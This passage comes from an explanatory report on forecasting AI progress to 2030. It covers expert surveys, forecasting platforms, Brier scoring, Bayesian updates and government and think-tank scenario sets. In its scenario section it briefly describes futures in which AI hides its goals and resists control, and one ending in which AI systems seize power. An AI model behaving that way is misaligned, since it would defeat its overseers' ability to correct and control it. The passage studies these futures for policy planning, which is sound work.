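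Some further acceleration in 2027 seems more likely than not, because AI is still taking over more of the research work. Acceleration that lasts until 2030 is much less certain. It requires the remaining human work to shrink quickly, the available chips to be enough for the necessary experiments, and the returns to research to be favourable.

Company data could distinguish between these possibilities fairly soon. If the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from 26% to 80%, researchers could work up to 3.7 times as fast under Amdahl's law, and progress would be about twice as fast by Greenblatt's formula. If the pace hardly changed despite that rise, compute would probably be the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists could then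 estimate the returns and the elasticity directly.

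## Asking experts and putting probabilities on the trajectories

Until companies publish such data, any forecast to 2030 has to rely partly on judgement. Some well-informed people expect AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, in 2027, while others expect it after 2050. Before using any of these dates, a forecaster needs to know who gave it, what question they were answering and how accurate such people's past forecasts have been.

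### Ways of collecting judgement

Interviews are best for questions that nobody can yet answer with a number. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry about what makes a training task useful, and Hobbs and colleagues interviewed experts for the OECD's scenarios. But an interviewer picks a few people and summarises their answers, so interviews rarely produce a forecast that anyone can score later.

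Surveys reach many more people. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and its December 2024 survey had over 1,000.

A repeated panel questions the same people each time, so a change in the answers comes from changed minds rather than a different sample. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main one for AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

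On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can post and revise forecasts, and a scoring system rewards accuracy. Metaculus's two main questions about general AI each had more than 1,800 forecasters by July 2026.

Forecasts by well-known individuals attract the most attention. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% probability of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

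| Source | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065) |
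| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 (middle half September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 (middle half March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Hassabis, 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

### How wording and definitions change the answer

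In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for every task, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. People seem to interpret the two phrases differently, so neither year deserves much weight by itself.

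LEAP's median AGI date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is around 2057, though combining medians from many people this way is only approximate. The institute's heading gives 2050 without the condition. A footnote to the same post uses a stricter definition, under which AI must outperform the best humans rather than those at the 90th percentile.

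The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave slow progress by 2030 a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%. But the panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, so forecasters should not use these figures as probabilities for the trajectories. A panellist who was almost certain of moderate progress might still expect 15% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 15% even though their own probability of rapid progress was close to zero. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

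Much of the gap between Metaculus's two dates comes from their different definitions. According to Longterm Wiki, the stricter one requires a system to pass a Turing test (hold a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's), show robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. A model could do most AI research and still fail the robotics part. Hassabis's proposed test is harder in another way, because a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

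Some forecasts do not define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will know how to grade it, although Benaich grades the report's predictions each year. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

Combining the answers also takes judgement. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give a few pairs of years and probabilities, and an analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then merges the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices that affect the headline date. For example, if three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, taking the mean gives 40% and taking the median gives 20%.

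### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that leaders of AI companies give dates between 2026 and 2029 for human-level AI, far earlier than the LEAP panel. Google DeepMind said in September that AGI was close, as it launched an institute to study the consequences (Constantin, 2026). Company leaders have an interest in early dates, which help to attract investors and staff. But they also see models that outsiders don't, so their forecasts are still informative.

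Other groups have biases that are harder to spot. People who answer a long survey about AGI may care about it more than those who ignore the invitation, and an academic who publishes on one narrow problem may know little about the frontier. Even the same people can change their forecasts a lot. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey, found that researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. In later surveys the date moved earlier, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone.

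Asking experts about a measure with a known trend avoids most arguments over definitions and exposes inconsistent answers. When the spring 2026 LEAP survey opened, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. Together, these answers imply that the time horizon would double every seven months until December, then every two and a half to three years. Few panellists can have meant to predict such an abrupt slowdown. Forecasters who ask experts for a date should therefore also ask for a growth rate, and show them any conflict between the two.

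### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A useful forecast needs more than calibration, because someone who always gives the average rate can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one event from another. The Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, measures both calibration and the ability to tell events apart.

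Suppose three invented forecasters answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and five of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | What happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | Five of the ten | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | Four of the first five, one of the others | 0.16 |
| C | 100% for five, 0% for the other five | The same as for B | 0.20 |

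B scored 0.2² = 0.04 on each of the eight events that went the expected way and 0.8² = 0.64 on each of the two that did not, for an average of 0.16. B and C sorted the events identically, but C scored worse for claiming certainty.

Scores are comparable only when the forecasts answer the same question. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls giving AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so that forecast scores 0.86. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. LEAP's first panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which scores 0.16. Much of the difference comes from the panel's deadline being 13 years later.

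### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts for 2025 were fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with the year's best results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

People who expected AGI soon did about as well on short-term forecasts as those who expected it late. This is some reason to doubt that short-term accuracy shows who is right about the long term.

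Most forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress in 2026. Todd expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel did, with FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of the year and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September. The researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's forecasts of the 80% time horizon became outdated fastest. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the panel's forecast for December.

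*Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out any reasoning, used data up to April 2026. Its median forecast was a 50% time horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028, and its estimate for the end of the decade was 30 minutes. By September, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary ones with longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without that assumption, the estimate would have been 2.5 hours. The end-of-decade forecast therefore came roughly true at least three years early, though it's unclear exactly how far above or below 30 minutes Astra was.

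In January, METR's long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40, because growth might have sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra replaced the forecast with a guess of over 100 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, at the top of the original range and well below the new guess. METR's tasks may understate what the models can do, but on the published numbers the new guess was further off than the original forecast.

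### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so this failure rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general.

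Metaculus forecasts have also been too early. In 2023 its forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By July 2026 they expected it in September 2027. The date slipped by 20 months over about three years, so the expected wait shortened by roughly half the time that passed. The AGI date behind *AI 2027* had slipped from 2027 to 2030 by January 2026, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting*, but the lead forecasters for *AI 2027* moved their dates earlier again that spring.

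Forecasters have generally underestimated AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers and expected it to replace people at work too soon. Todd also finds that most of them rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record on revenue is more mixed. Superforecasters' estimate of $90 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 had already proved too low by July, while Todd's own median of $225 billion for frontier developers now looks too high.

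Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives 2028 to 2035. This adjustment is crude because Todd derived it from much shorter forecasts, but it is probably better than accepting Hassabis's forecast as it stands or dismissing it as marketing.

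This record covers a short period in which progress sped up. The forecasting errors in mathematics, coding and time horizons are not independent, because the same few models beat expectations in all three. If progress slowed in 2027, the ranking of forecasters by accuracy could easily reverse.

AI systems now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Such tests can score only questions whose answers are already known, so they give little evidence about forecasts for 2030. Asking a model is still an easy way to get a second opinion on how a question is worded.

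### Probabilities for the four trajectories

The forecaster needs probabilities for a question about growth itself, such as the earlier one about how much METR's 50% time horizon will grow over 2029 and 2030. A predicted date for AGI isn't enough to identify the trajectory, because AGI in 2035 is compatible with steady growth, and AGI in 2029 could come just before a plateau.

It helps to split the problem by a condition that affects the outcome and that people can research separately. The table splits it by whether training compute keeps growing at least threefold a year until 2030, and gives each case a 50% chance. All the percentages are illustrative.

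| Trajectory | Growth over the two years | If compute keeps growing | If it does not | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Less than 2-fold | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Slowing | 2- to 11-fold | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Steady growth | 11- to 256-fold | 55% | 35% | 45% |
| Acceleration | More than 256-fold | 23% | 7% | 15% |

Each combined figure is the average of the two before it, weighted by the chance of each case. For slowing, that is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%.

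Splitting the forecast this way helps people find the source of their disagreement. If someone raises the chance of continued compute growth from 50% to 70%, the chance of acceleration rises only from 20% to 22%, steady growth rises from 45% to 49%, and slowing falls from 35% to 29%. Two people who are far apart on acceleration must therefore disagree mainly about what happens if compute does keep growing, so that is the more useful question for them to discuss.

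With four possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them. This forecast would score 0.45 if growth were steady and 1.25 if progress plateaued. Giving each trajectory 25% would score 0.75 whatever happened. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, their expected score is 0.65, so even a sound forecast for 2030 should beat equal probabilities only slightly.

### How one new result should change them

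Bayes' rule determines how much a new result should change the probability of each trajectory. The forecaster multiplies each trajectory's current probability by the chance of seeing the result if that trajectory is the true one, then divides each product by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose the top ECI score rises by less than 7 points in 2027, half the recent yearly rate. The forecaster has to estimate how likely such a small rise would be on each trajectory. The numbers here are again illustrative.

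| Trajectory | Before | Chance of a weak year | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Slowing | 35% | 35% | 12.25% | 61% |
| Steady growth | 45% | 10% | 4.5% | 22.5% |
| Acceleration | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 100% |

A weak year makes a plateau two and a half times as likely, but still improbable, because its probability started at 5% and a weak year is also consistent with slowing growth. Most of the shift in probability is from steady growth to slowing growth.

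The total of 20% is the probability the forecaster originally gave to a weak year. If the year isn't weak, which has a probability of 80%, the same calculation raises the probability of steady growth to 51% and lowers that of a plateau to 3%. Forecasters often skip this second update because nothing dramatic has happened, so they revise their forecasts only after bad news.

The third column matters most, and its values depend on other events. Almost everyone expects memory chips to be scarce in 2027, which could produce a weak year on any trajectory. If the chances in that column were 60%, 50%, 30% and 20%, the same result would leave the plateau at 8%, slowing at 47%, steady growth at 36% and acceleration at 8%. Forecasters should write this column down before the result arrives, because afterwards they will be tempted to choose numbers that justify their original forecast.

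Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A year of slow growth in the ECI, a flat time horizon and a slower fall in pretraining loss would mostly reflect the same few models, so a forecaster who treated them as three independent signs of a slowdown would become far too sure of one.

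## Writing scenarios that mark out the range

Scenario analysis lists the possible outcomes before anyone assigns them probabilities. Analysts describe the lowest and highest outcomes that the evidence allows, with a few distinct futures in between. The list matters because a forecaster who never considers that progress might advance rapidly and then stop will give that path no probability.

### From uncertainties to futures

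Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, which has published their working method:

1. They listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future, from chip supply to a public backlash.
2. They kept the nine that mattered most and did not simply follow from the others. They dropped job losses, for instance, because those depend largely on how well AI can work alone.
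3. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question. Automated AI research counts as "yes" if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast.
4. They combined the answers and threw out combinations that made no sense. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, and ruling out a single pair of answers removes a quarter of them. One such pair was an all-out AI race between the US and Chinese governments without automated research.
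5. They grouped the remaining combinations and wrote them up as year-by-year stories.
6. They asked 20 outside experts to find fault with the drafts. In the first version, an arms race ended in open conflict. Reviewers thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the final version has both endings.

The fourth step requires judgement and can skew the result. The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. The share of scenarios that end badly therefore does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

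GO-Science used a similar method in 2023, with over 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, of which 13 were coherent. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues based the OECD's scenarios on published research, expert interviews and foresight exercises, using evidence up to October 2025. They extrapolated trends only to make the scenarios more concrete. They described what AI could do in 2030 by scoring it on nine OECD indicators. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human ability.

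| Capability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
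| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Language and social skills get the same scores in the scenario where progress slows as in the one where it continues, so talking to a chatbot in 2030 would be a poor way to tell which had happened. The two scenarios differ in problem solving, memory and physical work.

The scale is coarse, so every score stays the same in the stalled scenario even though the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles once. The extrapolated task lengths separate the scenarios much more clearly. For general computer use, the extrapolated length for 2030 is three minutes if progress stalls, three hours if it slows and more than a month if it continues. The starting scores are also older than the rest of the evidence, because they describe the AI of late 2024.

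Each scenario comes with a cause, a historical parallel and two variants:

| Scenario | How it comes about | Parallel | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Current methods reach a ceiling, or money or compute runs short, and no major new method appears | Airliner speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960 | AI that improves only at narrow tasks; simple agents |
| Slows | Current methods mature, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | Simple robots; AI with weak social skills |
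| Continues | Compute and data keep growing, and methods keep improving | Moore's law, under which chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades | AI with poor memory; AI confined to digital work |
| Accelerates | Scaling continues, researchers make breakthroughs, and AI speeds up its own development | The cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 | AGI; superintelligence |

The parallels show that technologies have followed all four kinds of path, but not how often they followed each one. They can also mislead. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and nobody has found a comparable physical barrier for AI. Antibiotics better fit the worry that researchers have already found the easy improvements.

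The variants are included because the main scenarios assume that AI's present pattern of strengths and weaknesses will continue. In the poor-memory variant, for example, the memory score drops from 4 to 3. Problem solving and social interaction each lose a point too, since both depend on remembering what happened before.

### What the interviewed experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eight worked at universities, one worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and none worked at an AI company.

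The experts expected AI capabilities in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. They thought progress would be fastest in mathematics, programming and digital assistants, and slower in robotics, creativity and long-range planning. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some could imagine progress halting, some could imagine superintelligence by 2030, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

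The paper gives no probabilities because the experts had little confidence in their predictions, they disagreed with one another, and unknown developments could make any estimate wrong. Another reason is that the scenarios do not cover every possible outcome, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

Even so, the experts interviewed thought the middle scenarios more likely than the extremes. Presenting all four as equals hides this. Nine people are too few to support a percentage, and they spoke before the results of 2026, which came faster than most forecasters had expected. If these experts also underestimated the pace of progress, the faster scenarios are more likely than they thought.

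Hobbs and colleagues also judge likelihood. Their arguments against a stall include that some useful new methods will probably appear by 2030, and that even disappointing returns should bring some improvement. On their evidence, a complete stop is the least convincing of the four scenarios.

### The British and European sets

GO-Science's 2026 scenarios cover the effects of AI as well as its abilities. They differ on six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. A security score of 5 means that AI mostly does what its operators intend and misuse does limited harm.

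| Future | Capability | Wide access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. People stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable in Augmented Growth, while in Transformation Economy firms automate whole jobs and unemployment rises to recession levels. A labour ministry therefore could not predict unemployment from a forecast of AI capability alone, even a perfect one.

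Take-Off is the only future with the highest capability score, and it also has the lowest security score, with AI that hides its goals and resists control. Readers cannot tell from this set which problems come from fast progress and which from the loss of control. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* handles this better by splitting its own Take-off story in 2030 into one ending where AI broadly serves human welfare and another where AI systems seize power.

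The other four stories in that set are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Arms Race, and each also has two endings. They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer or several lead the field.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopts the OECD's four scenarios, which the OECD worked with the report's writers to include. The report's statement that progress by 2030 could range from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance therefore repeats the OECD's assessment and is not independent support for it.

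| Set | What it varies | Lowest outcome | Highest outcome | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Nine AI capabilities | Roughly the AI of 2025 | AI that matches or beats people at most or all mental work, with superintelligence as a variant | Probabilities; detailed effects on jobs and the economy |
| GO-Science | Capability and five social and political factors | Slower progress, but AI well beyond that of mid-2026 | AI that beats experts at virtually all mental work | Probabilities; a true plateau; any new UK policy |
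| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes-or-no conditions | A technical ceiling that appears during 2026 | Superintelligence before 2030 | Probabilities; most detail on particular industries |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The OECD's scenarios | As in the OECD paper | As in the OECD paper | Probabilities; the indicator scores and variants |

The other sets are not fully independent either. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised on both the British and the Centre's scenarios. Bengio, one of the OECD's nine interviewees, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the Centre's drafts. The four documents' agreement on a wide range is therefore weaker evidence for that range than agreement among four separate teams would be.

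### Testing the lower bounds

Claude Opus 4.6 most likely passed the limit for software tasks in the OECD's stalled scenario the same month the paper came out. The scenario's written description is also out of date. It has AI managing some university-level mathematics in 2030, but VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

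In the Centre's Plateau story, progress flattens further by late 2026, while a shortage of data and investment keeps companies from training larger models. In fact, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose five points that November, and four technology companies expected to spend up to $740 billion between them in 2026. A similar plateau could still happen, but it would have to begin later and from a higher level.

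GO-Science tried to avoid this problem by setting its lowest trajectory well above the AI of June 2026. In that trajectory, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and completes software tasks that take an expert days. By November, METR's time horizon was about a working week, and Claude had been writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code since the spring. Within six months, AI had come close to the parts of the 2030 trajectory that can be checked. It had not clearly reached the rest, such as acting as a dependable assistant that needs only occasional help.

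AI in late 2026 does not match any single column of the OECD's indicator table. In mathematics, it has passed the "slows" description, which puts AI reasoning at the level of a researcher, but in office work that needs judgement, it still falls short of professional standards. The OECD's narrow-tool variant, in which coding and theorem proving advance but other abilities do not, is closest to today's plateau argument, though it also needs a new starting point.

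Scenario writers can also move a future from one class to another without changing its story much. The scenarios that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew up in 2023 for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* included AI Wild West, which had a capability score of 3. Its nearest successor, Open Frontier, scores 1 because GO-Science now wants it to represent a slowdown.

### Testing the upper bounds

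The upper bounds have held up better, perhaps only because their dates have not arrived. In the Centre's Take-off story, AI agents triple the pace of research at two leading companies during 2027. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, which is compatible with that schedule but does not make the rest of the story likely.

In Take-off, the Centre assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year at first and more slowly later, which is oddly modest given that the actual rate up to 2025 was about fivefold. Its other scenarios start lower still, with Plateau at 2.5-fold. Take-off, the most extreme scenario, therefore depends on automated research, and no scenario assumes that compute keeps growing at its recent pace. A forecaster who wants the true upper end would need to test automated research and fivefold compute growth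 together.

### Paths that change midway

Hobbs and colleagues warn against reading the scenario names as single trajectories to 2030. Progress could, for example, be rapid until 2027 and then plateau. In both of GO-Science's low-capability futures, progress slows only after 2028. Progress can also speed up again after slowing. In one ending of the Centre's Plateau story, it does so when a last large training run succeeds in 2027.

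If the pace can change once, at the end of 2028, and each period can follow any of the four trajectories, there are 16 possible paths. A set of scenarios doesn't need to cover all 16, but it should include at least one in which the pace changes.

The next table shows where the time horizon would stay if progress stopped at different dates, assuming METR's November 2026 figure of about 40 hours is accurate.

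| Progress stops | If horizons double every 196 days until then | If they double every 131 days until then |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| End of 2027 | 1 working month | 2 working months |
| End of 2028 | Nearly 4 working months | 1.2 working years |
| End of 2029 | 1.1 working years | 8 working years |

A stop at the end of 2028 would count as a plateau in a question about growth over 2029 and 2030. Yet even at the slower rate, AI in 2030 would have a horizon of about 620 hours, slightly above the 585 hours that the OECD's rule gives for continued rapid progress. The same outcome would be a plateau by one definition and continued rapid progress by the other. A definition of "plateau" needs a date and a level, such as "no meaningful gain after 2028 on the best models of that year".

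### Whether a wide range helps anyone decide

If an analysis calls everything from a standstill to superintelligence plausible, almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong. A minister with a fixed budget also cannot prepare equally for every scenario, and a list of scenarios without probabilities gives no reason to favour one over another.

GO-Science says scenarios are for testing plans. Officials take a policy, ask how it would fare in each future, and keep or adapt the parts that work in several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also argues that governments should plan for several scenarios, because they could underestimate new capabilities or overreact to advances that never become useful. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin accepts that no tool reliably predicts AI's future, but values such exercises because they reduce surprises and give people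 a shared language.

This works well for cheap measures that are useful in every future, such as better monitoring of what AI can do, but less well when the right choice depends on which future occurs. A large retraining programme might suit Transformation Economy, be mostly unnecessary in Slow Burn, and fail in the Centre's Take-off story, where AI may be able to do the new jobs within a year.

Some of these decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose that preparing for acceleration costs £20 million, and that failing to prepare costs £200 million if acceleration comes and nothing if it doesn't. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was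 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If that were the event to prepare for, the minister should prepare according to the experts' estimate but not the superforecasters', and writing more scenarios would not resolve the disagreement.

When scenarios come without probabilities, the people who use them tend to supply their own. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care took GO-Science's five futures, assumed that AI would be highly capable, and tested its plans against only the three in which AI is most capable. That may be a sensible bet after 2026, but it leaves out the case in which the health service spends money expecting tools that arrive late. GO-Science does something similar when it puts likelihoods out of scope but gives as its first key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

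The objection therefore holds for expensive choices that suit only some futures, but for most other choices the reply is right. A set of scenarios is a good first step, but a forecaster should then add probabilities, even rough ones, and say which decisions would change if those probabilities were wrong.

### A checklist for judging a scenario set

1. When does the evidence end? The publication date can be misleading. GO-Science drew up its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025.
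2. Have the best current models already passed the lowest scenario? If so, raise the floor before using the set.
3. Does each scenario state both a level of capability in 2030 and the pace of progress at that point?
4. Does any path speed up, slow down or stop partway?
5. Does the set vary capability separately from safety, adoption and jobs, or does fast progress always bring the same consequences?
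6. Which combinations did the writers discard, and was it because they were impossible, unlikely or merely less interesting?
7. Who reviewed the scenarios, and did the same people work on the other sets that seem to confirm them?
8. What result, by what date, would rule each scenario out?
9. Would any decision differ between two of the scenarios? If not, one of them is taking the place of a more useful one.
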